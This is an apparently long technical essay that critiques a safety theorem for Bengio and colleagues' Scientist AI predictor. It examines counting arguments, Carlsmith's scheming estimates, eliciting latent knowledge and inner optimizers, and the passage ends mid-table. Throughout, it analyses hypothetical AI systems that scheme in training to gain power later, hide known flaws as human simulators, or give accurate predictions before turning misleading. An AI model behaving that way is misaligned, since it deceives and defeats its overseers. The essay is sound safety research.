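Training easily produces low-loss networks, but it draws them from $\nu_t$, not from the initialization distribution. If 1,000 trained predictors in a band all turn out to be safe, that is evidence about the trained share in that band. The developer still can't tell whether dangerous predictors were rare there from the start or whether this training method happened to avoid them, so the result is weak evidence about what another method would do. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics to probe the bands, but they concede that such probes could only refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, not certify it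 on their own.

The width of the bands causes another difficulty. Suppose the lowest band covers losses from 0 to 0.01, and random predictors fill the space around the posterior evenly. If there are a million questions and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the posterior, only a fraction $0.99^{500{,}000}$, or about $10^{-2182}$, of the band's initial population has a loss below 0.0099. A predictor that training has brought down to a loss of 0.001 is in the same band but has a much lower loss than almost all of that population. If predictors at 0.001 are more often dangerous than those near 0.01, the difference counts towards $C_{\text{bad}}$, even if training has no preference between predictors with the same loss.

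This is why the paper specifies "sufficiently narrow" bands. If a single band covered every loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the dangerous share of all random networks. That share might be tiny, but $C_{\text{bad}}$ could then be correspondingly huge. Anyone who reports either number should therefore also report the other and the band width.

### Training steps, saved versions and model sizes

The theorem applies to each training step separately. If the bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor is $10^{-14}$ per step and a run has a million steps, the chance that the predictor is dangerous at some point could be as high as $10^{-8}$. If the bound is one in a hundred, the theorem is consistent with nearly every run passing through a dangerous stage.

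Developers often save several versions during a run and deploy the one with the best scores. Even if they choose only by scores on the fixed dataset, as consequence-invariant training requires, the chosen version may not be typical of any particular step. The probability that it is dangerous is at most the bound for a single version multiplied by the number of saved versions. With 50 versions and a bound of one in a million, that's 1 in 20,000. The bounds for a list of harms must also be added together, since each choice of $H$ has its own dangerous set and its own two numbers.

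Model size matters too, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ apply only to a particular network, dataset and objective. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size divides $R_{\text{shell}}$ by 1,000 and multiplies $C_{\text{bad}}$ by 10,000. Dangerous predictors would become rarer at initialization, but the bound would grow tenfold each time. The theorem doesn't relate one size to another, so experiments on small networks support a claim about large ones only with evidence of how both numbers change with size.

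### What the theorem adds to the uniqueness argument

The limit result from the uniqueness argument involves no probability of drawing a bad predictor, but it doesn't give the number of training steps needed, so it can't support approving any particular trained predictor. Theorem 5.26 applies to the predictor at any chosen step, even in a run that stalled at a mediocre loss and will never converge. But it gives only a probability, which is only as accurate as the estimates of two numbers that are very hard to measure.

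The theorem's proof does not use the fact that the objective has a single best solution. The proof would also work if the bands grouped predictors by an unrelated quantity, such as the average size of their weights. Uniqueness matters only for interpreting the bands. Because the objective is zero at the posterior and nowhere else, a low loss indicates that a predictor agrees with the posterior on most of the training distribution. If the posterior is safe to deploy, this is some reason to expect few dangerous predictors in the lowest bands, though a predictor with a low average loss can still make large errors on rare questions.

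If the posterior isn't safe to deploy, predictors very close to it will probably be dangerous too, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be near 1. The theorem's proof doesn't require $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$, a premise of the limit result, but in practice the theorem needs this condition to give a useful bound.

### Harms outside the theorem's scope

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, but the formal definition would count a predictor as dangerous if such mistakes raised the log-odds of $H$ far enough. If a single mistake could cause the harm and 1% of the predictors in some band made that mistake, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.01. An enrichment factor of 100 would then bring the bound to 1, so the theorem would still hold but would offer no protection.

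They also exclude misuse, such as a person using accurate answers to do damage. They don't cover attacks through specially written questions, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

A flawed posterior is harder to notice. Because $a_H$ uses the posterior's probabilities rather than the true ones, a predictor could fall outside the dangerous set and still cause the harm. Even a careful estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ would not reveal this, because it would count the wrong set.

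The paper is recent (the current manuscript is dated July 14, 2026), and there seems to be no published criticism of the theorem itself so far. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post from before the theorem appeared, raises two objections to the wider proposal. The first is that the proposal doesn't fully account for the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The theorem only partly answers this, because it covers the predictor and not what people build with it. The second is that Bengio's method for making such a system would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The theorem assumes a training process that already meets the paper's requirements, so it doesn't address whether anyone can build the system.

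## Whether dangerous predictors are rare: the counting arguments

Nobody can sample the low-loss bands, so the case that only a small fraction of the predictors in them are dangerous rests on a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Bengio and colleagues use this form to argue that dangerous predictors are rare, and other researchers have used it to suggest that AI systems with hidden goals may be common.

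### The case for rarity

The argument excludes harms that one mistaken answer could easily cause, so a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the danger of many answers or be wrong by a very large amount. Its errors also have to be consistent with each other and with whatever innocent explanation people have for what they see.

A loss band roughly fixes how much a predictor disagrees with the posterior in total, but not where they disagree. The same amount of error could fall on questions about chemistry, football or tax law, and each answer could be too high or too low. The authors argue that only a tiny share of these arrangements would sustain one harmful plan, and that unaimed behaviour would almost never produce one of them.

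Their example is a predictor that acts as the safety filter for a mental-health chatbot. The harm $H$ is severe psychological damage to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to wear these people down gradually, and the predictor would have to approve 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1 in 100 predictors in the band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

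$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The authors add that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

The calculation also depends on fixing in advance which 10,000 replies matter. Suppose instead that the chatbot sends a million replies that could do damage, and wrongly approving any 10,000 of them would cause the harm. At an error rate of 1 in 100, an average predictor makes 10,000 errors, so about half of all predictors would be dangerous. Any particular set of 10,000 errors still has a probability of about $10^{-20{,}000}$, but there are about $10^{24{,}319}$ such sets.

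The bound in Appendix B of the 2026 paper has a term for this, $\log N_H$, where $N_H$ is the number of harmful patterns. In the paper, this term is expected to be at most roughly proportional to the number of coordinated errors. That holds in this example, where $\log N_H$ is about 5.6 per error in natural logarithms. But the rarity of each error contributes only 4.6, so the number of patterns outweighs the rarity of the errors.

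### The geometry behind the claim

Appendix B gives a more general argument. A predictor's errors form an arrow that starts at the posterior, in a space with one direction for each of $d$ questions. All the arrows in a narrow loss band have about the same length. Suppose $m$ of the directions matter for the harm. Let $v$ be the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in those directions, and suppose a predictor can be dangerous only if $v$ reaches a threshold $v_{\text{bad}}$.

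If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the average value of $v$ is $m/d$. Lemma B.5 states that, for thresholds above this average,

$$\Pr(v \ge v_{\text{bad}}) \le \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{d}{2}\, D\!\left(v_{\text{bad}} \,\|\, \tfrac{m}{d}\right)\right],$$

where $D(a \,\|\, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two proportions are. With a million directions, 100 of them relevant to the harm, and a threshold of 0.01, the average share is 0.0001. $D$ is then about 0.0362, the exponent is about −18,100, and the bound is about $10^{-7861}$.

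That figure is too small because the lemma has the two arguments of $D$ in the wrong order. For example, with two harm directions out of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.02, the probability is exactly $0.98^{499}$, or about 0.00004, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0000007. Swapping the arguments gives the standard bound for this distribution. In the original example, the corrected bound is about $10^{-2060}$, so dangerous predictors would still be extraordinarily rare if errors pointed in random directions.

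With only 1,000 directions, 100 of them relevant to the harm, the average share is 0.1. This is ten times the threshold, so the lemma doesn't apply, and nearly every predictor would exceed the threshold.

Real predictors answer far more than a million questions, which might seem to make danger rarer still. But this follows only if the threshold stays at 1% of the total error as the number of questions grows. Harm depends on how wrong the predictor is about the harm questions, and not on what share of all its errors they make up. Suppose that the typical squared error per question stays the same, and that the harm needs squared errors $r$ times as large as the typical ones. For large $d$, the corrected bound is then about

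$$\exp\!\left[-\tfrac{m}{2}\,(r - 1 - \ln r)\right],$$

and $d$ has dropped out. With 100 harm directions, this is about $10^{-35}$ for $r = 4$ and about two in ten million for $r = 2$. For $r = 1$ there is no bound at all. (Squared lengths ignore whether an answer is too high or too low. If those were independent coin tosses, requiring all 100 errors to have the dangerous sign would divide each figure by a further $10^{30}$.)

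The paper covers this case by letting the threshold vary between loss bands, but the argument for rarity then depends less on the number of questions. Dangerous predictors are most plausibly rare in the lowest bands, where typical errors are small and a harmful error is many times larger.

### From random directions to real networks

The lemma describes an idealised population in which errors point evenly in all directions. Real networks start from the initialization distribution, so Bengio and colleagues add a correction. In a band $B$, their bound on the dangerous share at initialization is

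$$\exp\!\left[K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\right].$$

$\Psi_B$ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rare as the number of directions, $d_B$, increases. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how much more often real initialization produces dangerous predictors than the idealised population does. The authors assume that $\Psi_B$ is positive and don't estimate $K_B^{\mu}$. In their conclusion, they describe the claim that the dangerous fraction is small as a conjecture that they have not formally established for any specific scenario.

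They do suggest that initialization could help. Networks often start with log-odds near zero, meaning probabilities near 0.5, so they rarely give a harm a very low probability. But their filter compares the estimated risk if the system releases a reply with the estimated risk if it doesn't, and lets the reply through if the two log-odds differ by less than a threshold. An untrained network that gives about 0.5 in both cases estimates almost no rise in risk, so the reply can pass. Starting near 0.5 would be reassuring if the filter instead withheld every reply whose estimated risk was above a fixed level.

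This matters little if the system releases only the network's own uninformative probabilities. It matters more in the chatbot example, where a separate system writes the replies. If that chatbot is harmful without a filter, a large share of the predictors in the highest loss bands could be dangerous. The overall dangerous fraction would then be large even if danger were very rare at low loss, which is another reason to work band by band.

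### One cause, many errors

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ is irrelevant if a single cause can produce all 10,000 errors. One such cause is a general tendency to predict that releases have almost no effect on harm. The filter's two estimates would then be nearly equal each time, and it would approve everything. Lowering both estimates by the same amount of log-odds wouldn't mislead the filter, because the difference between them would stay the same. If one predictor in $10^9$ in some band has the tendency to underrate the effect of releases, and this is enough to make it dangerous, the dangerous fraction of that band is at least $10^{-9}$.

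Statistics on ordinary errors might not reveal such a habit. Suppose one predictor in a billion has the habit and makes all 10,000 errors in the pattern, while the others make each error independently 1% of the time. Across predictors, the correlation between any two errors is then about one in ten million, which no feasible experiment could distinguish from zero. Yet the habit raises the probability of the whole pattern from $10^{-20{,}000}$ to $10^{-9}$.

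If training made dangerous predictors ten million times more common, a bound of $10^{-9}$ would rise to 1 in 100, but a bound of $10^{-20{,}000}$ would still be negligible.

Bengio and colleagues define the "harm coordination dimension", the $m$ of the lemma, as the effective number of *independent* errors that must occur together, which allows for errors with a shared cause. If all the errors have one cause, $m$ is closer to 1 than to 10,000. But elsewhere they give the number of critical wrong safety judgments as an example of $m$. The two numbers are equal only if each error has its own cause, which is doubtful in a neural network, where every answer depends on many of the same weights. For example, the language models that McCoy and colleagues tested got a whole class of sentence pairs wrong because of one shortcut.

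An inner optimizer would be another shared cause of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that harm still requires a structured pattern of errors, whatever their source, and that such patterns are geometrically rare. This doesn't answer the objection. An optimizer whose plan required 10,000 errors could produce all of them, so the number of errors required doesn't determine how rare such an optimizer is.

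They come closer to answering it when they discuss "systematic semantic collapse", in which a predictor misreads a whole class of statements in a way that favours the harm. They count this as dangerous, but they expect it to clash with the training objective, which penalises a predictor for treating paraphrases differently or accepting contradictions. That is a good reason to expect training to penalise clumsy misreadings. But a predictor that underrated every release equally would treat paraphrases alike, so the penalty would have to come from conflicts with other things it gets right.

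Broad habits are also easier to detect. If a predictor underrates every kind of harm, a modest test using questions about harm with known answers would reveal it. A predictor that underrates only the harm from slow psychological influence could pass a test about poisons and malware and still make all the chatbot errors.

### Errors that barely change the loss

The arrow picture also gives every question equal weight in the loss. This is why Bengio and colleagues warn, in Remark B.4, about flat directions, along which a predictor's answers can change a lot while the loss hardly rises.

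In the example with a million questions, suppose the 100 harm questions each carry one ten-thousandth of the weight of any other question. If the only limit on errors is their effect on the loss, typical squared errors on the harm questions are 10,000 times as large as elsewhere. The squared errors on the harm questions then add up to about as much as those on the other 999,900 questions combined. The average share of squared error in the harm directions rises from 0.0001 to about 0.5, far above the threshold of 0.01, so dangerous predictors are no longer rare.

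Conversely, if the loss penalises harmful errors heavily, dangerous predictors are even rarer than the arrow picture suggests. Guaranteeing training weight for safety questions helps make them rarer, though it does little about errors on very small probabilities.

### The count that points the other way

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to scheme. A system that performs well without scheming needs a goal much closer to what the training rewards. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without it.

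This argument has a strict and a weaker version. In the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers get high scores in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. In the weaker version, which Carlsmith calls "hazy", there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. He finds the weaker version more convincing but concedes that it isn't especially principled.

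Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is goal-directed, understands its own situation, is somewhat above human level, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks. He also warned that comparing numbers of goals can mislead if it ignores how strongly training selects among them. For example, a schemer must work out when to behave well, and that extra effort may lower its score.

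His conclusion could be right even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare. He asks what share of goal-directed, situationally aware systems would be schemers, while Bengio and colleagues ask what share of all predictors in a loss band would be dangerous. If one predictor in $10^{12}$ is goal-directed and 90% of goal-directed predictors are schemers, schemers still make up less than one in $10^{12}$ of all predictors. Whether dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on how many predictors are goal-directed, which neither argument establishes.

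### The objection from networks that learn to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a well-known objection to Carlsmith's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog. They argue that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. There are far more ways to memorise the training examples than to generalise, because a network that memorises can give any answers to new questions, while one that generalises has to give specific ones.

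They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all the examples. If these functions were all equally likely, the chance of getting at least half of the unseen sums right would be roughly $10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, networks trained on this problem do generalise to unseen sums.

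Bad solutions have been found in practice. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new data. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same problem reached 98.5%, even though poisoned solutions were nearby in weight space.

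Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, someone who divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gets 50% for any event. They reject both the strict and the weaker argument for scheming, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

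The addition example is also a problem for the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. One procedure for addition gets all fifty million unseen sums right, though this looks impossible if we multiply the probabilities as if the answers were independent. The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ in the chatbot example comes from the same multiplication. So we can't infer that dangerous predictors are rare from the number of answers that have to agree. The addition example doesn't show that they are common either, because the training examples reward correct addition, while consequence-invariant training is designed not to reward a predictor for enabling harm.

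### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. Suppose a network's weights amount to 1,000 bits, the general rule for addition needs 100, and storing the training examples needs 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free, so $2^{900}$ settings implement it. Memorising leaves 400 bits free, so only $2^{400}$ settings do that. If each of those settings behaves differently on new sums, memorising accounts for $2^{400}$ functions and the rule for only one, but the rule still has $2^{500}$ times as many settings.

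This defends counting as a method but doesn't settle whether it predicts scheming. In a comment below the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short specification leaves many bits free and so accounts for many settings. If a network's design includes a goal but leaves its content to chance, most of those settings will contain goals that nobody wanted. Byrnes accepts that randomly initialized networks can't deceive anyone or plan far ahead, but his argument assumes that training has already produced a powerful system that can.

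Another commenter pointed to an experiment in which a system was trained on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. The commenter concluded that the number of rules that fit the training data is, alone, a poor guide to what a network will learn.

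Carlsmith has defended his weaker argument on different grounds. He thinks we can learn something about networks' inductive bias from the fact that they generalise, but that this bias need not disfavour schemers, because a schemer can pursue the same goal in training and afterwards. Anyone who treats successful generalisation as evidence against scheming therefore has to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it.

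### Functions, weight settings and programs

What we count can change the estimated share of dangerous predictors by thousands of orders of magnitude. In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot errors, if we count functions and treat each answer as a separate choice with a 1% chance of error, the share is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Suppose that the network's estimates of what a release would change all depend on one weight, and that the filter fails whenever this weight is more than six standard deviations below its mean. If developers draw the weight from a normal distribution, the filter will fail in about one network in $10^9$. If we count programs instead, and an instruction to ignore the effect of releases takes 30 bits, a random program would contain it at the relevant place with probability $2^{-30}$, which is also about one in $10^9$. The two figures agree only because the example uses convenient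 numbers. They would differ if the instruction were longer or the weights were arranged differently.

Random weight settings are the right population for the dangerous fraction as Bengio and colleagues define it. Developers draw weights from the initialization distribution, so the definition doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. But the assumptions of independent errors and evenly spread arrows do rely on something like it, because they give equal weight to possibilities without evidence that networks do the same. All the uncertainty about that step is contained in $K_B^{\mu}$, which nobody has measured. Counting programs by their length is only a substitute for counting weight settings, and whether training favours predictors in proportion to their share of weight settings is a separate question.

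### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should accept a figure for the dangerous fraction only if it is given for a stated network, method of drawing the weights, and loss band. If the figure was calculated for an idealised population, the reviewer should also require an upper limit on $K_B^{\mu}$ to show that real networks are similar enough to that population, since calling the population neutral does not show this.

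Estimates of how rare dangerous predictors are should also count causes instead of errors. For each harm, this means looking for the simplest single fault that would make the filter fail repeatedly, such as ignoring the effect of a release, and estimating how common that fault is. The fraction of predictors that are dangerous is at least as large as the fraction with the most common fault that is enough to make a predictor dangerous, however many wrong answers that fault produces. The estimate then has to add the other routes to the harm, including those that nobody planned for.

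The authors should show how much each of these faults would raise the loss, using the weights that training will give to the questions. If a fault barely raises the loss, the geometric argument gives little reason to expect it to be rare at low loss.

Finally, they should test the same method on a property whose frequency is already known. A reviewer could ask how often the method predicts that networks will learn addition, or what share of McCoy and colleagues' models it predicts will rely on a shortcut. If the method implies that a network could almost never learn to add, its estimate for dangerous predictors is no more trustworthy than that result.

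## Whether simplicity favours honest prediction

Neural networks can learn to add, even though addition is only one of a vast number of rules that would fit their training examples. A common explanation is that training favours simple solutions. Supporters of goal-free predictors hope that training will favour these predictors for the same reason, because a system that only predicts seems simpler than one that also pursues a goal.

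Simplicity can matter both through the Scientist AI's prior, which favours short explanations, and through the inductive bias of training. A theory that is short in words and equations may be hard for a network to learn, so an argument about the prior doesn't automatically apply to the network.

### The price of a goal

In section 3.7.6 of the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior disfavours hidden goals. A theory of the world consists of variables and the causal links between them, and adding an agent with its own goals takes extra bits. Ten extra bits divide the prior probability by 1,024, and 100 divide it by about $10^{30}$. Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agentic behaviour to need many more than 10.

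They also expect such a theory to fit the data less well. The network that approximates the posterior has limited size and computing time. If it uses some of that computation on a long plan for taking power, its predictions get worse elsewhere. They add that this threat needs more research.

The loss of accuracy may be tiny, though. A planning routine that runs on one question in a million takes almost no computing time from the others. It would still occupy some of the network's weights, which the network then couldn't use for anything else.

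The calculation with bits also treats the goal as an addition to a theory that is already complete. A theory with an addition that explains nothing new always has a lower prior than the same theory without it. But if a goal-directed part replaces something longer, the total description gets shorter, and the prior favours the version with the goal.

### One fact behind many statements

An honest predictor has to answer questions about the world with its best estimate of the facts, although most of its dataset only records what people claimed. Assumption 4.10 of the 2026 paper is that, with enough data, the theories with the most posterior weight will typically give facts a central role. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts cause most human beliefs, and that one fact can explain statements in many different contexts. Facts also constrain each other, whereas the records of two people's contradictory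 claims can both be true.

For example, suppose 1,000 sources state whether a compound is toxic, and 990 of them say that it is. Recording each statement separately takes 1,000 bits. An account that starts from whether the compound is in fact toxic takes 1 bit for that fact and about 78 bits to identify the ten sources that got it wrong. The second account is about 920 bits shorter, so a prior based on length gives it far more weight.

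However, the description is shorter because the statements share one cause, and that cause doesn't have to be the truth. "Most people believe the compound is toxic" also takes 1 bit and leaves the same ten exceptions. If all the sources had copied one mistaken textbook, the shared belief would explain their statements better than the fact would. The dataset favours the fact only if it includes records that the belief can't explain, such as laboratory measurements.

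Remark 4.7 of the paper relies on many such records. The meaning of "the compound is toxic" has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences and contradictions across many authors and languages. A wrong meaning might fit some of these but would need extra bits to cover the exceptions.

This is persuasive for toxicity, which has consequences in chemistry, animal studies and hospital records. It is less persuasive for statements that few observations bear on, and the safety filter often depends on such statements. For example, the filter may depend on a statement about someone's intentions, which the paper lists among the things nobody can observe directly. The paper describes its assumptions about meaning as premises that developers should test in any concrete system.

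### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

In 2021, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues described the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem, which is how to make a model report what it has worked out and not just what looks right to people. An honest reporter puts the network's own estimate of a fact into words, while a human simulator predicts what a well-informed person would say.

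The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers wherever well-informed people are right. Suppose a program has a security flaw that the network can detect but no human reviewer would notice. If asked for the probability that the program has a flaw, the honest reporter might answer 0.95 and the human simulator 0.02.

The human simulator has no goal, so the added complexity of describing a goal doesn't count against it. It may also be simple to describe. The predictor has to answer questions about what sources claimed, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a good one would keep all the information needed to predict text as well as an ordinary language model does. The predictor therefore needs a model of human speakers anyway. Using that model for factual questions might take only a short instruction, such as "answer as a careful expert would". An honest reporter instead needs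 a way to translate the network's internal representations into sentences, including for facts that no human has put into words.

However, there is a reasonable argument that simplicity favours the honest reporter. If facts cause beliefs and beliefs cause statements, a network that predicts an expert's statements must already connect the facts to the words. The honest reporter can use that connection without modelling the expert, which may make it shorter. This argument works for facts that experts know, but not for the hidden flaw. The experts' statements don't depend on the flaw, so predicting them never teaches the network to describe it.

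Data can sometimes overcome a difference in length. Suppose the human simulator is 20 bits shorter, so the prior odds favour it by about a million to one. Each independent record that confirms a flaw like this one multiplies the odds for the honest reporter by 0.95/0.02, which is worth about 5.6 bits, so four such records would outweigh the 20 bits.

But those records don't rule out a slightly different human simulator, one that predicts what people would say after seeing all the evidence that eventually reached the dataset. In all four cases someone found the flaw, or there would be no record of it, so this simulator gets them right too. It goes wrong only on flaws that nobody ever finds, and the dataset can't contain examples of those.

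The Scientist AI has some protection against this, because its factual records include measurements, proofs and program outputs, which can contradict what every expert believes. The protection is strongest in mathematics and code, where such records are plentiful, and weakest for slow social or psychological harms.

The 2026 design also makes the Explainer write out its reasoning. Whenever a source claims something, the Explainer has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. The training objective penalises reasoning whose steps don't support its conclusion, which should catch explanations that are only decorative. It may not catch a good human simulator, because a careful expert's reasoning is usually coherent even when the expert has missed something.

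Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem, because a network may represent things that it can't express in sentences. They rely instead on the argument that harmful patterns of errors are rare. That argument does little to rule out harmful errors here, because a human simulator's errors all come from underrating every danger that experts would overlook.

A unique optimum doesn't guarantee honest prediction either. The posterior gives exactly one probability to "this program has a flaw", but that probability depends on what those words mean in the most likely theories. The 2026 paper concedes that skill with language doesn't guarantee that an unobserved variable has its intended meaning. If the simplest theories tied the words to expert opinion, the human simulator would be the unique optimum, and more training would bring the predictor closer to it.

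### Search as a form of compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a maze to argue that a preference for short descriptions may also favour inner optimizers. Suppose the maze has 1,000 forks with two options at each. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general search procedure for solving any maze might take 300, however long the maze is. A training method that preferred short descriptions could then produce the search procedure, even if the training data contained only this one maze.

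They also use a simple model to show why varied tasks favour search. Training can improve a network's performance by tuning separate rules for each situation, or by building a network that searches for good answers when it runs. Let $P$ be the total effort available in training, $N$ the number of situations that need different rules, and $x$ the amount of search that the network does each time. If building that ability costs $f(x)$, the total effort that goes into each situation is

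$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose training uses 1,000 units of effort to add each unit of search. With 100 situations, adding a unit of search means 10 fewer units of tuning for each situation, in exchange for 1 unit of search. With 10,000 situations, it means only 0.1 fewer units of tuning for each, in exchange for the same unit of search. Search is therefore the better use of effort once there are more than 1,000 situations. The Scientist AI has to answer questions about almost everything, so by this measure its task favours search. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

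Learning to predict people may also lead a network to learn search. To predict a strong chess player's next move, it may need to look for good moves itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that can reason about other people's optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own. This weakens the argument that goals take many extra bits to specify. If the predictor already needs a planner to model human planners, it only needs an added instruction to apply that planner to its own answers. That instruction might take 10 bits, while a planner built from nothing would take thousands.

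Simplicity favours adding those 10 bits only if they save more than 10 bits elsewhere. In the maze, search saves 700 bits because it produces the turns that training rewards. Searching for answers that would give the predictor power saves nothing if honest answers already fit the data. So compression gives a fairly good reason to expect predictors that search for accurate answers, but a much weaker reason to expect ones that search for answers that would give them power.

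Training may not determine what a network searches for. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and the difference appears only when it meets a blue door. A predictor could similarly learn to look for answers that match the evidence, or for answers that will later prove correct. On a fixed dataset, both objectives favour the same answers, because no answer can change a past event. After release, the predictor could achieve the second objective by giving self-fulfilling answers. Neither objective is obviously simpler, and training would distinguish them only if it included questions on which they favour different answers.

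Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour inner optimizers and a penalty on computing time to disfavour them, because search takes time on every question while stored rules are quick to apply. This partly supports the 2025 paper's argument that limited computing time discourages planning. The Scientist AI also has no memory between questions, which makes search harder because it can't store intermediate results from one question to the next. Within a single question, however, the Explainer gives it extra time and written intermediate steps, which make search easier.

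Gradient descent might be unable to find even a short and efficient search procedure, because it needs a path of gradual improvements and a partly formed search procedure may be no better than none. It's therefore hard to say whether the simplicity bias of real training methods favours inner optimizers at all.

### Strategic agents inside simple theories

The posterior itself might also give weight to theories that explain the data but contain hidden goals, a worry that Bengio and colleagues credit to Christiano. They again reply that such goals take extra bits to describe. But a theory can give rise to an agent without describing it, as the laws of physics do with people.

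A short program could likewise describe a simple world in which intelligent agents eventually arise. If these agents worked out that someone was using part of the program's output as predictions, they could keep that output accurate for a long time and then make it misleading when it mattered. The program would need bits to specify the laws of its world and which part of the output to read, but none to specify the agents' goals. If it had matched every record so far, we could not reject it on the basis of the data.

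This scenario is very speculative, but it matters for the uniqueness argument because it concerns the target of training. If such programs had most of the posterior weight, a perfectly trained predictor would reproduce their misleading answers.

Averaging over theories gives some protection against deceptive theories if they have little weight. Suppose the honest theories assign a harm a probability of one in ten thousand, and a deceptive theory with weight $w$ assigns it zero. The average is $(1 - w)/10{,}000$, so the deceptive theory would need 99% of the weight to lower the estimate by a factor of 100.

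In Appendix C.3 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective. If a theory involving such an agent came to dominate the posterior, they expect people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also expect the theory to make the filter more cautious, because it would assign a high probability to harm from the agent.

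This is a good answer for theories about a malicious agent in our world, which would predict what that agent does. It is less convincing for theories whose predictions an agent chooses. Such an agent could choose reassuring predictions and an innocent explanation. If its theory dominated the posterior, the agent would also be choosing the predictor's answers about what explains the data.

The claim that the filter would become more cautious also has a problem. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the honest theories imply that release raises the risk of harm from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-odds then rise by 4.6, far above a filter threshold of 0.01. But if 2% of the weight goes to a theory in which a malicious agent causes the harm whatever the system does, the average risk is about 2.01% with release and 2.00% without it. The log-odds then rise by only about 0.005,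 and the filter releases the answer.

A theory that predicts harm makes the filter more cautious only if the harm depends on the release. If the theory predicts harm either way, giving it even a small weight can hide a hundredfold increase in risk. The paper's measure of danger, $a_H$, has the same weakness because it is also a difference in log-odds under the posterior. Designers might avoid this by comparing release with withholding inside each theory before averaging. Theories with 98% of the weight would then show a rise of 4.6 in log-odds.

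### When a simpler solution beats the best one

Training can also favour a simpler solution over one that fits the data better. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that training may therefore settle on a bad solution even if the objective's unique optimum is exactly what the developers want. This directly challenges the uniqueness argument.

They use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same behaviour. The learner starts with a prior over the network's weights and updates it on $n$ training examples. The resulting posterior over weights is separate from the Scientist AI's posterior $P_n$ about the world.

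For large $n$, each solution has a score of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The posterior probability of the weights around a solution is proportional to $e$ raised to minus this score, so a lower score is better.

The complexity $\lambda$ depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. If a weight $w$ has a best value of 0 and the loss rises as $w^2$, then with $n$ examples, values of $w$ up to about $n^{-1/2}$ fit nearly as well as 0. The logarithm of that range is about $-\frac{1}{2}\ln n$, so this weight contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the loss rises only as $w^4$, the range is about $n^{-1/4}$ and the contribution is 1/4. A weight that has no effect contributes nothing. Simple solutions have a low $\lambda$ because they leave many weights free to vary.

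Now compare a simple, wrong solution with a complex, right one. Let $\delta$ be the extra loss of the wrong solution and $\kappa$ the extra complexity of the right one. The learner prefers the wrong solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\kappa}{\delta}.$$

If 2,000 extra weights contribute 1/2 each, $\kappa$ is 1,000. If $\delta$ is also 0.001 nats, the right-hand side is one million, and the two solutions are tied at about 16.6 million examples.

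| Examples | Cost of the wrong solution's worse fit (nats) | Saving from its simplicity (nats) | Preferred solution |
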